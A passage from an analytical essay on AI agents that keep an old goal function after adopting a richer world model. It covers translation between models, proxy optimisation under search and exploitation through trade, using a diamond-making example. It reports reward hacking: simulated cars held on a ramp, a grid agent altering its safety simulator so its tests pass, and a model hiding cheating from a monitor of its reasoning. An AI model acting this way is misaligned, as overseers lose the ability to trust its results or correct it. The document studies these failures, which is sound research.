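The effect of a default score of zero depends on where the makers put zero on their scale. They had no reason to care about this, because adding 1,000 points to every old state changes none of the agent's choices within the old model. But if the default stays at zero after that change, plan D scores 1,100, while plan E, with a 90% chance of 1,200 and a 10% chance of the default, scores 1,080. The agent switches to plan D, so the position of zero determines whether it uses the press. If the agent otherwise expected a negative score,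 a default of zero would give it a reason to crush everything.

Replacing the default of zero with another constant wouldn't change the choices of the agent in *Ontology identification* that ignored every universe without fundamental carbon atoms. That agent can't change what its universe is made of, so the constant would add the same amount to every plan. The diamond maker, however, can decide whether to make matter without atoms, so the value of that matter affects its choice.

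With the worst value as the default, the agent avoids states that nobody has judged. It also gives up plans that may be harmless, since the makers might regard a crushed batch as mere waste. Neutron stars already exist, so if a world containing any such matter has no counterpart, every plan gets −1,000 and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. To avoid this, the makers would have to apply the default to each part of the world separately, which is easy for a goal that adds up kilograms but not for every goal. An agent with this default would also have a reason to stop people from making new kinds of matter.

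Which old state is nearest depends on how the agent measures similarity. If it compares densities, it may decide that matter without atoms most resembles diamond, which packs more atoms into a cubic centimetre than any other material at ordinary pressure. It would then give that matter the full score. If it compares chemical bonds, the closest match could be a gas whose atoms don't bond. De Blanc's method also picks the nearest old states, which it takes to be those that behave most similarly.

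If such states go unjudged, the agent can't calculate the plan's expected utility without another rule. It could average over only the outcomes it can judge, but then a plan with a 1% chance of making 1,000 kg and a 99% chance of crushing everything would score 1,000. It could instead reject every plan that might lead to an unjudged state. But a good physical model will probably give almost any plan a tiny chance of reaching one, so the makers would have to choose how much risk to allow.

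The agent could also ask its makers. However, *Ontology identification* points out that the agent may not know whom to ask if its instructions identify its programmers as things made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields.

### When a good translation exists

A fitting procedure always produces some φ. Research on causal abstraction examines when a simple model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine their values, and an intervention sets some of the variables to chosen values. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines a map τ from the detailed model's states to the simple model's states. In the anchored agent, τ would be a φ that assigns each new state to exactly one old state.

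Their definition requires τ to map every detailed state to a simple one and to reach every simple state. Matter without atoms violates the first requirement. The case of the Christian who lost her faith violates the second, because her new model has no state that corresponds to God being pleased.

The definition also requires two calculations to give the same answer for every permitted intervention under all outside conditions. The first applies the intervention in the detailed model, then translates the result. The second translates the intervention and the outside conditions, then computes the result in the simple model.

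Beckers and Halpern impose these requirements because an earlier definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues, was too easy to satisfy. Under that definition, two unrelated models could each count as a transformation of the other if each was considered in only one situation and nobody intervened. The designers of an anchored agent could make the same mistake by checking φ only in a few familiar situations.

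Whether a translation is faithful also depends on what the agent can do. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a detailed model contains an object's mass, velocity and height, and a simple model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. If the object is moving and above the ground, doubling its mass doubles both energies. But any mass above zero is compatible with any pair of energies, so under their definition, setting the mass alone translates to doing nothing in the simple model. The two models then give different energies. Beckers and Halpern get a valid abstraction by allowing only interventions that set all three variables together.

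A main benefit of a better model is that it helps an anchored agent find new ways to intervene, but these may break the agent's translation of new states into old ones. For example, a translation that works perfectly while the agent can only press, cut and store carbon may fail once the agent can alter nuclei.

Beckers and Halpern expected the most useful abstractions to be "constructive", meaning that each variable in the simple model summarises its own separate group of detailed variables. An abstraction is "strong" if it remains valid under all interventions in the simple model, and they conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps with some minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. So even if φ is faithful, the makers may not be able to check it one concept at a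 time by finding the part of the new model that stands for carbon, then the part that stands for bonds.

All these definitions require exact agreement, but Beckers and Halpern acknowledge that most real mappings between levels are only approximately correct. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) builds on their definition to address approximate mappings.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask whether someone can know, before seeing the new model, that a concept will translate. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with hidden variables, called latents, but their latents may differ greatly. In the anchored agent, Alice would be the old model and Bob the new one.

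Their theorem assumes that each agent's latent "mediates" between the observables, so that once the agent knows the latent, learning X₁ gives it no further information about X₂. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is also "redundant", meaning that X₁ alone is enough to determine it and so is X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

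Bob's latent must determine Alice's because it carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Alice's latent, which can be read from either of them, is part of that information. Conversely, if every latent Bob could use determines Alice's, then Alice's can be read from either variable. Bob could use X₁ itself, since it carries all the information it shares with X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂.

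Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large region gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one region is almost no help in predicting the motion in another region far enough away. This helps with de Blanc's example of an agent that had to control a temperature and then learned quantum physics. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about two regions of the gas and explains the connection between them, it must contain enough information to determine the temperature, even if it doesn't include atoms.

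The theorem shows that the temperature can in principle be found in the agent's new model, but not how to find it. Natural latents also don't always exist. For one to exist in the exact case, each observable must determine some common quantity, and the observables must be independent once that quantity is known. The guarantee also covers only the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly, so it doesn't help the diamond maker with nuclear reactions, which the old model ruled out.

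Condensation, a theory Eisenstat published in 2025, makes a similar claim about concepts in general. According to *Elementary condensation*, the claim is roughly that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. The agreement again depends on the data, so it doesn't settle how to treat things that the makers had never observed.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that their result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most flips in each batch were heads. She thinks every possible bias is equally likely. The two batches nearly always agree, and on average the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

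That is an average over all the coins she might have. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. For those coins, the result of a batch is uncertain by roughly a full bit, so knowing the bias hardly helps predict it. If an agent could choose Carol's coin, it could choose one of these.

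## How search finds the outcomes the old model misjudges

A translation that is accurate on average can still mislead an agent that picks its plans by score. A plan may score highest because it is very good or because the old model overrates its result, and the agent can't tell which from the score. This problem affects even scoring by translation, the only one of the three procedures that chose the right diamond plan.

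### The error in a translated score

Suppose that φ sends every new state to exactly one old state. Write P(x | π) for the probability that plan π leads to some new state that φ translates as x. The plan's score is then

V(π) = Σₓ P(x | π) U0(x).

The plan's intended value, W(π), is the average of W over the new states it might lead to. One can calculate this average in two steps, first within each group of merged states and then across the groups:

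W(π) = Σₓ P(x | π) E[W | φ(s) = x, π].

The term E[W | φ(s) = x, π] is the average of W over the new states that φ translates as x, weighted by how likely the plan is to produce each of them. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the error:

V(π) − W(π) = Σₓ P(x | π) (U0(x) − E[W | φ(s) = x, π]).

The score is right for every plan if E[W | φ(s) = x, π] = U0(x) for every plan π and old state x. Errors on different old states could also cancel out, but the agent's makers shouldn't count on that, because an agent that looks for high scores will favour plans that lead to overrated states and avoid those that lead to underrated ones.

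The merged states can differ in value. Suppose x is "100 kg of diamond", a batch of ordinary stones is worth 100, and a dangerously radioactive batch is worth −500. If every known method produces a radioactive batch 1% of the time, the average value is 94, and makers who set U0(x) = 94 will score all those methods correctly. Then the agent invents a method that produces radioactive batches half the time. The intended value of this method is −200, but U0 still scores it 94 because it has only one number for x.

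### Small worlds

Leonard Savage, whose theorem supports pairing probabilities with utilities, called a simplified decision problem of this kind a "small world". In his example, a man called Jones chooses between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and going without a car. In the small world, each choice has a certain outcome. But the value of owning a convertible depends on many things Jones doesn't know, so in a more detailed problem each of the three outcomes is itself a gamble.

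U0(x) is the value assigned to such a gamble, and it is correct only for certain odds. The philosopher James Joyce, who also discusses small worlds, treats the fully detailed problem as the standard. On his view, an agent may rely on the simplified problem if it has good reason to think the detailed one would lead to the same choice.

People use small worlds because they can't work through the large one. The anchored agent, by contrast, predicts outcomes in the large world but evaluates them in the small one. It can predict that a new plan will change the odds among the states that φ merges into x, but it has no utilities for those states.

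The makers probably had good reason to rely on the small world when they wrote U0, because merging the isotopes did no harm for the mined and pressed diamonds they knew about. Even in living things, only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, and mined diamonds are so old that almost none is left. Pressing diamonds from the irradiated graphite of a nuclear reactor raises that proportion. Such a plan is often new because it uses something the old model leaves out, so new plans tend to have outcomes that the old model misjudges.

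*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) distinguishes "weather-like" tasks from "climate-like" ones. In weather-like tasks, forecasters use the same model hundreds or thousands of times and compare each forecast with what happened. In climate-like tasks, they may have only one forecast and no record to check it against, so they have to rely on expert judgement. The old model may have an excellent record on ordinary diamond presses, but judging a plan that uses nuclear reactions is a climate-like task.

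Their own forecasting systems display a "purple light" when nobody should interpret the model in the usual way, for example because it has entered a region it has never explored. Such an alarm could catch new states that have no counterpart in the old model. It would miss merged states if it monitored only the old model, where a batch of radioactive stones looks like 100 kg of normal diamond.

### A thousand ways to make diamond

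Suppose the agent has 1,000 ways to make diamond. Of these, 990 yield 100 kg of ordinary diamond, with an intended value of 100. The other 10 yield 102 kg of dangerously radioactive diamond, with an intended value of −500. U0 is the number of kilograms of diamond produced.

Choosing a route at random would give an average value of 94, but an agent that maximises the score picks one of the 10 dangerous routes, which scores 102 and is worth −500.

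The extra 2 kg may come from the carbon-14, since an atom of it weighs about a sixth more than an ordinary carbon atom. If φ preserves the stones' mass, replacing 12% of their atoms with carbon-14 raises the score from 100 to 102. In the old model all carbon atoms weigh the same, so the makers could count either kilograms or atoms without affecting any choice. If φ had preserved the number of atoms instead, all 1,000 routes would have tied.

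Making the planning model more accurate is enough to cause the loss, even if the scorer stays the same. If the agent had kept planning with the old model, which predicts 100 kg from every route, it would have had no reason to prefer one route to another. Choosing at random would have given an average value of 94. With the new model, which correctly predicts the extra 2 kg, the value falls to −500.

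Searching more has a similar effect. The table shows the average intended value for an agent that draws routes at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the one with the highest score. The last column adds 1,000 routes that produce nothing and have a score and an intended value of zero.

| Routes drawn | Average value, 1,000 routes | Average value, with 1,000 failures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 47 |
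| 5 | 71 | 82 |
| 10 | 43 | 71 |
| 50 | −137 | −33 |
| 100 | −280 | −137 |
| 1,000 | −500 | −496 |

Once the list includes failures, a small search helps because it eliminates them before the agent is likely to find a dangerous route. Developers who tested the agent on small searches would see it improve. They might also be reassured by the correlation between score and intended value, which is 0.74 across the 2,000 routes.

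Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call this pattern "Goldilocks' law" in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that knows its environment and pursues a flawed goal, with a penalty for straying from a harmless default policy. They prove that if the default policies differ somewhat in how well they turn out, some goal and penalty strength let the agent do better than the default, even when its makers can communicate very little about what they want. The theorem does not specify how strong the penalty should be.

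*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that when a goal stands in for what people want, more capable systems can exploit subtler gaps between the two without deceiving anyone. The diamond maker could describe every route truthfully and still choose a dangerous one, unless it followed a more cautious rule than maximising the score. Outsiders could also profit from its indifference between states that the old model treats as the same.

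### How many mistakes it takes

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate a scorer must be for its makers to rule out such results. In the paper's simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, each with an intended value between 0 and 1. The makers can guarantee only that the scorer is wrong about at most a certain share of the states.

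If no state is perfect, meaning worth exactly 1, a single scoring mistake is enough to mislead a sufficiently powerful agent. If the scorer agrees with W everywhere except at the worst state, which it scores as 1, the agent will almost certainly end up in that state. If some states are perfect and W takes at least three different values, the number of mistakes needed is one more than the number of perfect states, because the scorer must also underrate each perfect state.

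Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. The true value of the outcome is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The scorer scores the first three outcomes correctly but gives the crash a 1.

One of their models of optimisation makes the probability of each state proportional to p × e^(kg), where p is its initial probability, g is its score and k measures the agent's power. If all four states start equally likely, the average intended value falls from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and less than 0.01 at k = 50. With a correct scorer, it would be 0.87 at k = 10.

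When states vary continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough. Even if the makers require the scorer to be nearly right almost everywhere, a catastrophic scorer will pass if its only serious errors are in a small enough region around the worst state.

These theorems show that such scorers exist, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Cross and colleagues call their own spike unnatural and expect most natural scorers that pass a strict test to be good. The anchored agent gives the same score to all new states that φ maps to the same old state, so its scorer can spike at a single new state only if φ maps no other new state to that old state. If φ maps both good and bad new states to the top-scoring old state, the result depends on how the agent breaks ties. The scorer then isn't catastrophic by Cross and colleagues' definition, which requires every way of optimising to end badly.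 In the diamond example, tie-breaking doesn't help because every route that scores 102 is dangerous.

A limit on the largest error gives the makers a real guarantee. Suppose the score of every plan is within ε of its intended value. Let π̂ be the plan with the highest score and π* the plan with the highest intended value. Then

W(π̂) ≥ V(π̂) − ε ≥ V(π*) − ε ≥ W(π*) − 2ε,

so the agent loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. Across the 1,000 routes, the average error is only about 6, but the largest is 602.

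Even a uniformly small error may be too large if the agent can benefit from it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The flawed reward also gives M/20 for being at a stepping stone towards the goal. An agent that maximises its average reward will stay at the stepping stone forever. The guarantee still applies, but M/20 is large compared with the average reward from the real goal.

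### Goals that omit something valuable

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies goals that leave out some of what people value. An old model produces such a goal whenever it has no term for something that matters, such as the isotopic purity of a diamond.

They describe a state of the world by a list of attributes. Intended value increases with every attribute, but the agent's goal depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. Each attribute has a minimum level.

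Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise, the agent could reduce that attribute a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its goal, and get a higher score. Removing carbon-14 from graphite takes energy that could have gone into making more diamond, so an agent that counts only kilograms of diamond will eventually stop removing it.

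The second theorem gives a condition under which the final state can be arbitrarily bad, whereas the first doesn't show that it is bad at all. The condition concerns the states that the resources would allow if the attributes had no lowest levels. For any level of value, the set of these states worth at least that much must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Any change that goes far enough therefore either needs more resources than there are or makes the world worse than the chosen level.

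If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete goal eventually pushes the world's value to or below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If the condition fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete goal.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example that shows how much depends on the lowest level a neglected value can reach. In it, people value happiness, h, and beauty, b, and the value of a state is h + b. Resources limit them to 2ʰ + 2ᵇ ≤ 20, and neither can go below zero. The best state has about 3.32 of each. An agent that cares only about happiness raises it to about 4.25 and drives beauty to zero, for a total value of 4.25. That is worse than a starting state with 3 of each, but slightly better than one with 2 of each.

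If beauty could fall to −10 instead, the agent would give up ten more units of it to raise happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32. The total value would be about −5.68.

The compactness condition can fail without harm. In another of Neth's examples, resources limit h + b to 5, the value of a state is h + 2b, and the agent cares only about beauty (b). It puts everything into beauty, which also maximizes total value. The agent may also have no reason to neglect an omitted attribute if that attribute takes no resources or is a by-product of something in its goal.

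Neth also objects that the condition rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, such as a scale on which nothing can be worse than −1,000. Optimisation can clearly do harm on such a scale too. He therefore proposes Actual Balance, a condition which requires that some omitted attribute is now above its lowest level, and that every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level would be worse than the present. If this holds and the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, that state is worse than the starting state.

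The makers of an anchored agent would find Actual Balance easier to think about than compactness. They can ask whether any amount of diamond would make up for the worst possible contamination. But they can ask this only about attributes they have thought of. Neth's argument also concerns only the long run, so they can't use it to predict how soon the harm would start.

A goal can also include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. Cross and colleagues consider an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. They prove that any combination in which neither can rise without the other falling is the best one under some goal that values both. This holds even when the agent serves as many meals as it can and gives up on satisfaction completely.

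### How much the makers would have to specify

The makers could respond by putting more of what they want into U0. Marklund and colleagues estimate how much information this would take, assuming that the goal depends on the environment only through what the makers want. U0 roughly fits this assumption, because the makers wrote it before anyone had the new model.

They compare two ways of acting in ignorance. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot with a random goal will reshape the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two. Their theorem says that, to stay above the threshold on average, the goal must carry at least

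D / a

bits of information about what the makers want. Here a is the highest chance that any one outcome has of being attainable for an agent that tries to bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a coin whose chance of heads equals the threshold and one whose chance equals a slightly raised version of the average result of pursuing a random goal.

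Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the makers might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes in case most turn out to be unattainable. But D grows only logarithmically as acceptable results become rarer. If the threshold is 0.5, and the second coin's chance and a are both one in a million, the bound is about 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte, which the makers could easily supply. The bound becomes impractically large when a is far smaller. If even a capable agent had, on average, at most one chance in a billion billion of attaining any particular outcome, the same calculation would give about a million terabytes.

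The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. A second version assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, with equal values within each group and independent values between groups. If the groups were the merged states, the merging would be harmless because all the outcomes in a merged state would have the same value. But independence between groups doesn't fit the diamond maker, since 101 kg of ordinary diamond is worth about as much as 100 kg.

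Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent raises the sensors' thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent's makers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they would have to think of all the others in advance.

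### Experiments with stronger agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out an early systematic test of how flawed goals affect more capable agents. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards across four simulations (road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid) and measured the results with the true reward. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

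Their tests include three kinds of flawed reward. A misweighted reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. An "ontological" reward uses a different measure for the same concept. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right thing in only part of the area that matters.

| Flaw | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly at some size |
|---|---|---|---|
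| Misweighted | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The traffic simulation has the clearest ontological flaw. The true reward was for short commutes, but the agents were rewarded for a high average speed, which seems much the same. They controlled some of the cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge while only slightly delaying the other cars, but large ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to slow down.

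A made-up example shows how keeping a car on the ramp can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 21 travel at 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If it stays on the ramp and the others travel at 30, the average is 28.6, even though the waiting driver never completes the trip. Average speed is a good guide to travel time as long as every car keeps moving, but the large networks found behaviour that keeps some cars stopped.

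In the COVID simulation, Pan and colleagues also varied how many people the authorities tested for infection. More testing gave the agent better information, but the flawed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. Of their experiments, this comes closest to giving a planner a better model without changing its scorer, but the effect was small.

The difference between ontological and misweighted rewards is suggestive, but four cases of each are too few to establish it. Two of the three harmful ontological rewards also left out a factor (political in the COVID simulation, economic in the blood-sugar one), so they fit the theorem about omitted attributes just as well. "Ontological" here refers to the choice of measure, and none of the agents replaced a model of the world with one that contained different kinds of things.

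Later experiments used language models. Neth cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that optimising against a simplified model of people's preferences produces a similar curve, with real quality rising and then falling. Cross and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks while a weaker model read its written reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. With too much of this training, the stronger model still cheated at a significant rate but kept its intentions out of its written reasoning.

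Baker and colleagues' experiment set a stronger optimiser against a fixed, weaker evaluator, but it resembles scoring by interpretation more than scoring by translation, because the evaluator judged evidence that the agent produced. A translated score would depend on what the agent predicted its code would do, so hiding its reasons wouldn't improve the score. The experiment also didn't change the agent's ontology. A direct test would give a planner a model with new kinds of states, keep the old scorer, and compare the results with those of the same planner using its original model.

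*Alignment via Generalization* recommends testing a system on requirements that its training left out. Such a test would reveal the stopped cars if one of those requirements limited travel time. To work on the anchored agent, the test would have to include a requirement that distinguishes between states the old model merges, and nobody can write such a requirement in the old model's terms.

### When the old scorer stays right

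Better planning is an improvement if nobody cares about the differences between merged states. If, for each old state x, W is the same for all the new states that φ translates as x, and U0(x) equals that value, the error is zero for every plan, no matter how much the agent searches. The new model then helps the agent achieve the original goal.

Something similar happened in Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment. The agents flew a plane and got their reward for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and they earned points by passing more checkpoints, so the flawed reward remained a good guide. (Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.)

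The makers may also be safe when the differences do matter to them. If the 10 dangerous routes yielded 98 kg instead of 102, a random choice would still be worth 94 on average, but the maximiser would avoid those routes and get 100. Better planning would protect the makers from a danger the scorer can't represent. This would be luck, though, since nothing in U0 makes dangerous stones lighter.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a more dependable case, in which the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its present level. If its goal values the other attributes correctly when the omitted ones are at that level, its score equals the intended value. A diamond maker that kept the isotopes in their natural proportions could therefore use the old scorer safely in this respect. But someone has to use the new model to identify which attributes to hold fixed.

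Carbon-13 shows that a merged difference can do little harm. This stable isotope makes up about 1% of natural carbon, and a jeweller would hardly care how much of it a diamond contained. Its atoms are about 8% heavier than those of carbon-12, so an agent that counted kilograms might make its diamonds almost entirely from carbon-13. What would have been 100 kg of diamond would then weigh about 108 kg, with the same number of atoms. If the agent's makers saw no value in the extra weight, and the score had no other errors, they would lose at most 8 points compared with the best plan. Physicists who wanted the diamonds for quantum sensors would lose much more, because the magnetism of carbon-13 nuclei interferes with the measurements.

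## How other agents can exploit the difference between the models

An anchored agent may deal with people or machines that know as much nuclear physics as it does and care about differences that its goal ignores. They can bring it outcomes that the old model misjudges, even if its own search would never have found them. However, decision theory implies that nobody can trade the agent into a loss that it would recognise, as long as it scores plans by translation and φ never changes.

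### Why a fixed translation protects the agent

Suppose φ covers every state of the new model. The agent can then give each new state s the utility

U1(s) = Σₓ φ(x | s) U0(x),

and a plan's score becomes

V(π) = Σₛ P1(s | π) U1(s).

This is the ordinary expected utility formula, with probabilities and utilities that apply to the same states. Someone who watched the agent trade could not tell it apart from an agent whose makers had originally written U1 for the new model.

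Philosophers often test an agent's preferences by asking whether someone could exploit them. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a dean who is hiring a professor. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because in each case the more prestigious job pays only a little less. But the candidate also prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the assistant job pays a lot more. Starting from a contract for the full professorship, the dean swaps it for the assistant job, then the associate job, then the full professorship again, and charges $20 for each swap. The candidate ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and someone with such preferences is called a "money pump" because the dean can repeat the swaps.

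A candidate who foresaw the scheme could accept the assistant professorship and refuse to go any further. However, Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes a money pump that works even on agents with foresight, because the exploiter is persistent.

The anchored agent is safe even without foresight. It accepts a swap only if its score will be higher after the swap and any payment. A series of such swaps can't return it to where it started with less diamond, because that would score lower than its starting position.

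A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement on Bayesian epistemology in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simple example. Someone who is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false will pay $1.02 for two bets that together pay exactly $1.

The anchored agent avoids a certain loss because P1 is a proper probability distribution. If U0 counts kilograms of diamond and all bets are in diamond, the expected gain from several bets is the sum of the expected gains from each. The agent accepts only bets with an expected gain of zero or more, so together they can't guarantee a loss.

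This argument assumes that φ is defined for every new state and doesn't change. It also assumes that the agent evaluates every offer with P1 and updates P1 by conditionalisation, which means that after learning E, its probability for A becomes its earlier probability for A given E. Finally, it assumes that the number of bets is finite. An article on Dutch books in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by McGee about agents whose utilities have no upper limit, such as an agent that measures success in kilograms of diamond. Such an agent may accept an infinite series of bets that each have a positive expected value but together guarantee a loss. Nobody could settle infinitely many bets, so this is hardly a practical worry.

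The trader must also know no more than the agent. *Money-Pump Arguments* excludes better-informed exploiters because an agent can lose to one without being irrational.

### Ordinary diamond for radioactive diamond

The protection covers losses measured by U1, but the makers care about the intended value, W. Suppose the agent has 100 kg of ordinary diamond, and its score depends on how much diamond it will have in a year, so radioactive decay hardly matters. A trader offers 1.01 kg of carbon-14 diamond for each kilogram of ordinary diamond. Since φ translates both as carbon, the agent accepts and trades away all 100 kg.

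The trade raises the agent's score from 100 to 101. If the makers value ordinary diamond at 1 per kilogram and radioactive diamond at −5, the intended value falls from 100 to −505. The trader gets 100 kg of ordinary diamond and gets rid of material that might have been expensive to store. Limiting the agent's own search would not have helped, because the trader found the plan.

The agent could do even worse in an ordinary market where nobody is trying to exploit it. If most people dislike radioactive stones, the stones will be cheap, and the more people dislike them, the better the trade looks to the agent. At a price of 1 kg of ordinary diamond for 10 kg of radioactive diamond, the agent would exchange its entire stock for 1,000 kg of radioactive diamond, with an intended value of −5,000. With a horizon of 5,700 years, it would still accept any offer of more than about 2 kg of radioactive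 diamond for 1 kg of ordinary diamond.

The most direct repair is to give the two kinds of diamond different values. But the makers must then learn enough about isotopes to value them. They must also extend the goal beyond the old model's terms, although they had kept it in those terms so that they could read it. The repair also covers only this one difference between the models, and a trader can look for another.

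A broader fix is to forbid any swap that changes a feature the old model can't represent. A strict version would stop almost all trade, since no two stones have exactly the same mixture of isotopes. The makers could allow small differences, but they would have to decide what counts as small and limit the total change across many trades. The agent would also refuse some harmless offers, such as slightly more diamond with extra carbon-13.

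### Trade with someone who is unaware

Economists have studied trades that look similar, in which one party can't conceive of something the other knows. They call this unawareness, and distinguish it from uncertainty, where a person has thought of a possibility but doesn't know whether it will happen.

In *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013) ask when such people will bet against each other. In one of their examples, a company's shares are worth $100 each. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower that value by $20 but has never thought of an innovation that might raise it. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Both are therefore keen to trade at $100 a share.

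People have a common prior if they would agree on all probabilities given the same information. In standard theory, such people don't trade on differences in information alone. Heifetz and colleagues show that when people may be unaware of different things, such trade can occur in some states even with a common prior. But they prove that there still can't be common certainty that both sides strictly prefer to trade. Common certainty means that both are certain of it, both are certain that the other is certain, and so on.

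The anchored agent is aware of everything relevant to the diamond swap. It can state the half-life of carbon-14 and explain why the trader wants to get rid of it. The agent and the trader can have common certainty that both strictly prefer the swap. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns trade based on different information, and these two are trading because they want different things. An economist would see an ordinary gain from trade, since both sides get what they want. The loss falls on the agent's makers, who aren't party to the swap.

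Disclosing the facts would not protect the agent from this kind of exploitation. If the company's owner tells the buyer about the lawsuit, the buyer can offer a lower price. But the agent would accept the same swaps even if a trader labeled every stone "carbon-14" and attached a safety report, because it already knows the facts and gives them no weight when it judges outcomes.

Courts interpret ambiguous terms in a contract against the party that drafted it, under a rule called contra proferentem. Board and Chung use a model of unawareness to justify this rule in *Object-based unawareness*. The rule would make sense, for instance, if the drafter might have worded a clause to take advantage of something the other side had never considered.

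The rule would not help here, because the contract for the swap is clear and both parties understand it. If any document is ambiguous, it is U0, which the makers drafted before they had thought about isotopes. Interpreting "diamond" against its drafters would favour the agent's view that carbon-14 counts, even though the drafters were the unaware party.

### Tickets on radioactive decay

An agent that scores each plan by running it through the old model (replay) can also accept trades that it predicts will lose. Suppose a trader offers the agent 0.01 kg of ordinary diamond for a ticket that pays 1 kg of ordinary diamond if any atom in a certain gram of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen within the next second.

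In the old model, carbon never changes, so the agent expects to keep the 0.01 kg and never pay out. But about 165 billion atoms in a gram of carbon-14 decay every second, so under the new model a payout is practically certain. The agent sells the ticket, loses 0.99 kg, and is willing to sell another, so after 1,000 tickets it has lost 990 kg.

The planner predicts all this, but the scorer determines whether the agent sells. The agent wouldn't even buy the same ticket for 0.5 kg as insurance. Buying it would protect the agent from half the loss, but the old model would score the purchase as giving up 0.5 kg for nothing.

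The agent's own new model predicts the loss, so this trade meets the condition in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the exploiter must not know more than the agent. Strictly speaking, it isn't a Dutch book against the old model, because P0 obeys the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can obey the axioms and still face a sure loss by giving a known truth a probability below 1. An agent that replays plans does this whenever it knows something the old model rules out.

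The old model contains both carbon and nitrogen atoms, so it can describe the decay, but it gives the decay a probability of zero. The agent will therefore sell the ticket for any positive price. By contrast, someone who had never thought of carbon turning into nitrogen would have no price for the ticket. Schipper, Meier and Heifetz compare unawareness with zero-probability belief in the working-paper version of their study.

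The agent can lose money without betting on impossible events. It sells a ticket on an event for any price above the event's probability in the old model and buys one for any price below. A trader who believes the new model can expect to gain almost the difference between the two models' probabilities on each ticket. The largest such difference for any event is called the total variation distance between the models' predictions. For tickets on carbon-14, this distance is almost 1, the maximum possible.

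The agent would gain little protection by refusing to bet on events that its old model rules out. The trader could instead offer a bet on a radiation detector, which the agent would use the old model to price as a bet on faulty equipment.

A better repair is to score by translation, so that the agent uses P1 to value every ticket. But the agent then needs φ, which replay does not require, and its makers can no longer repeat the whole calculation themselves. A simpler option is to let the planner veto any trade that it expects to leave less diamond. This requires a translation only for easy cases, such as handing over a kilogram of ordinary stones. The veto would stop the ticket sales, but replay would still undervalue any plan that relies on nuclear reactions.

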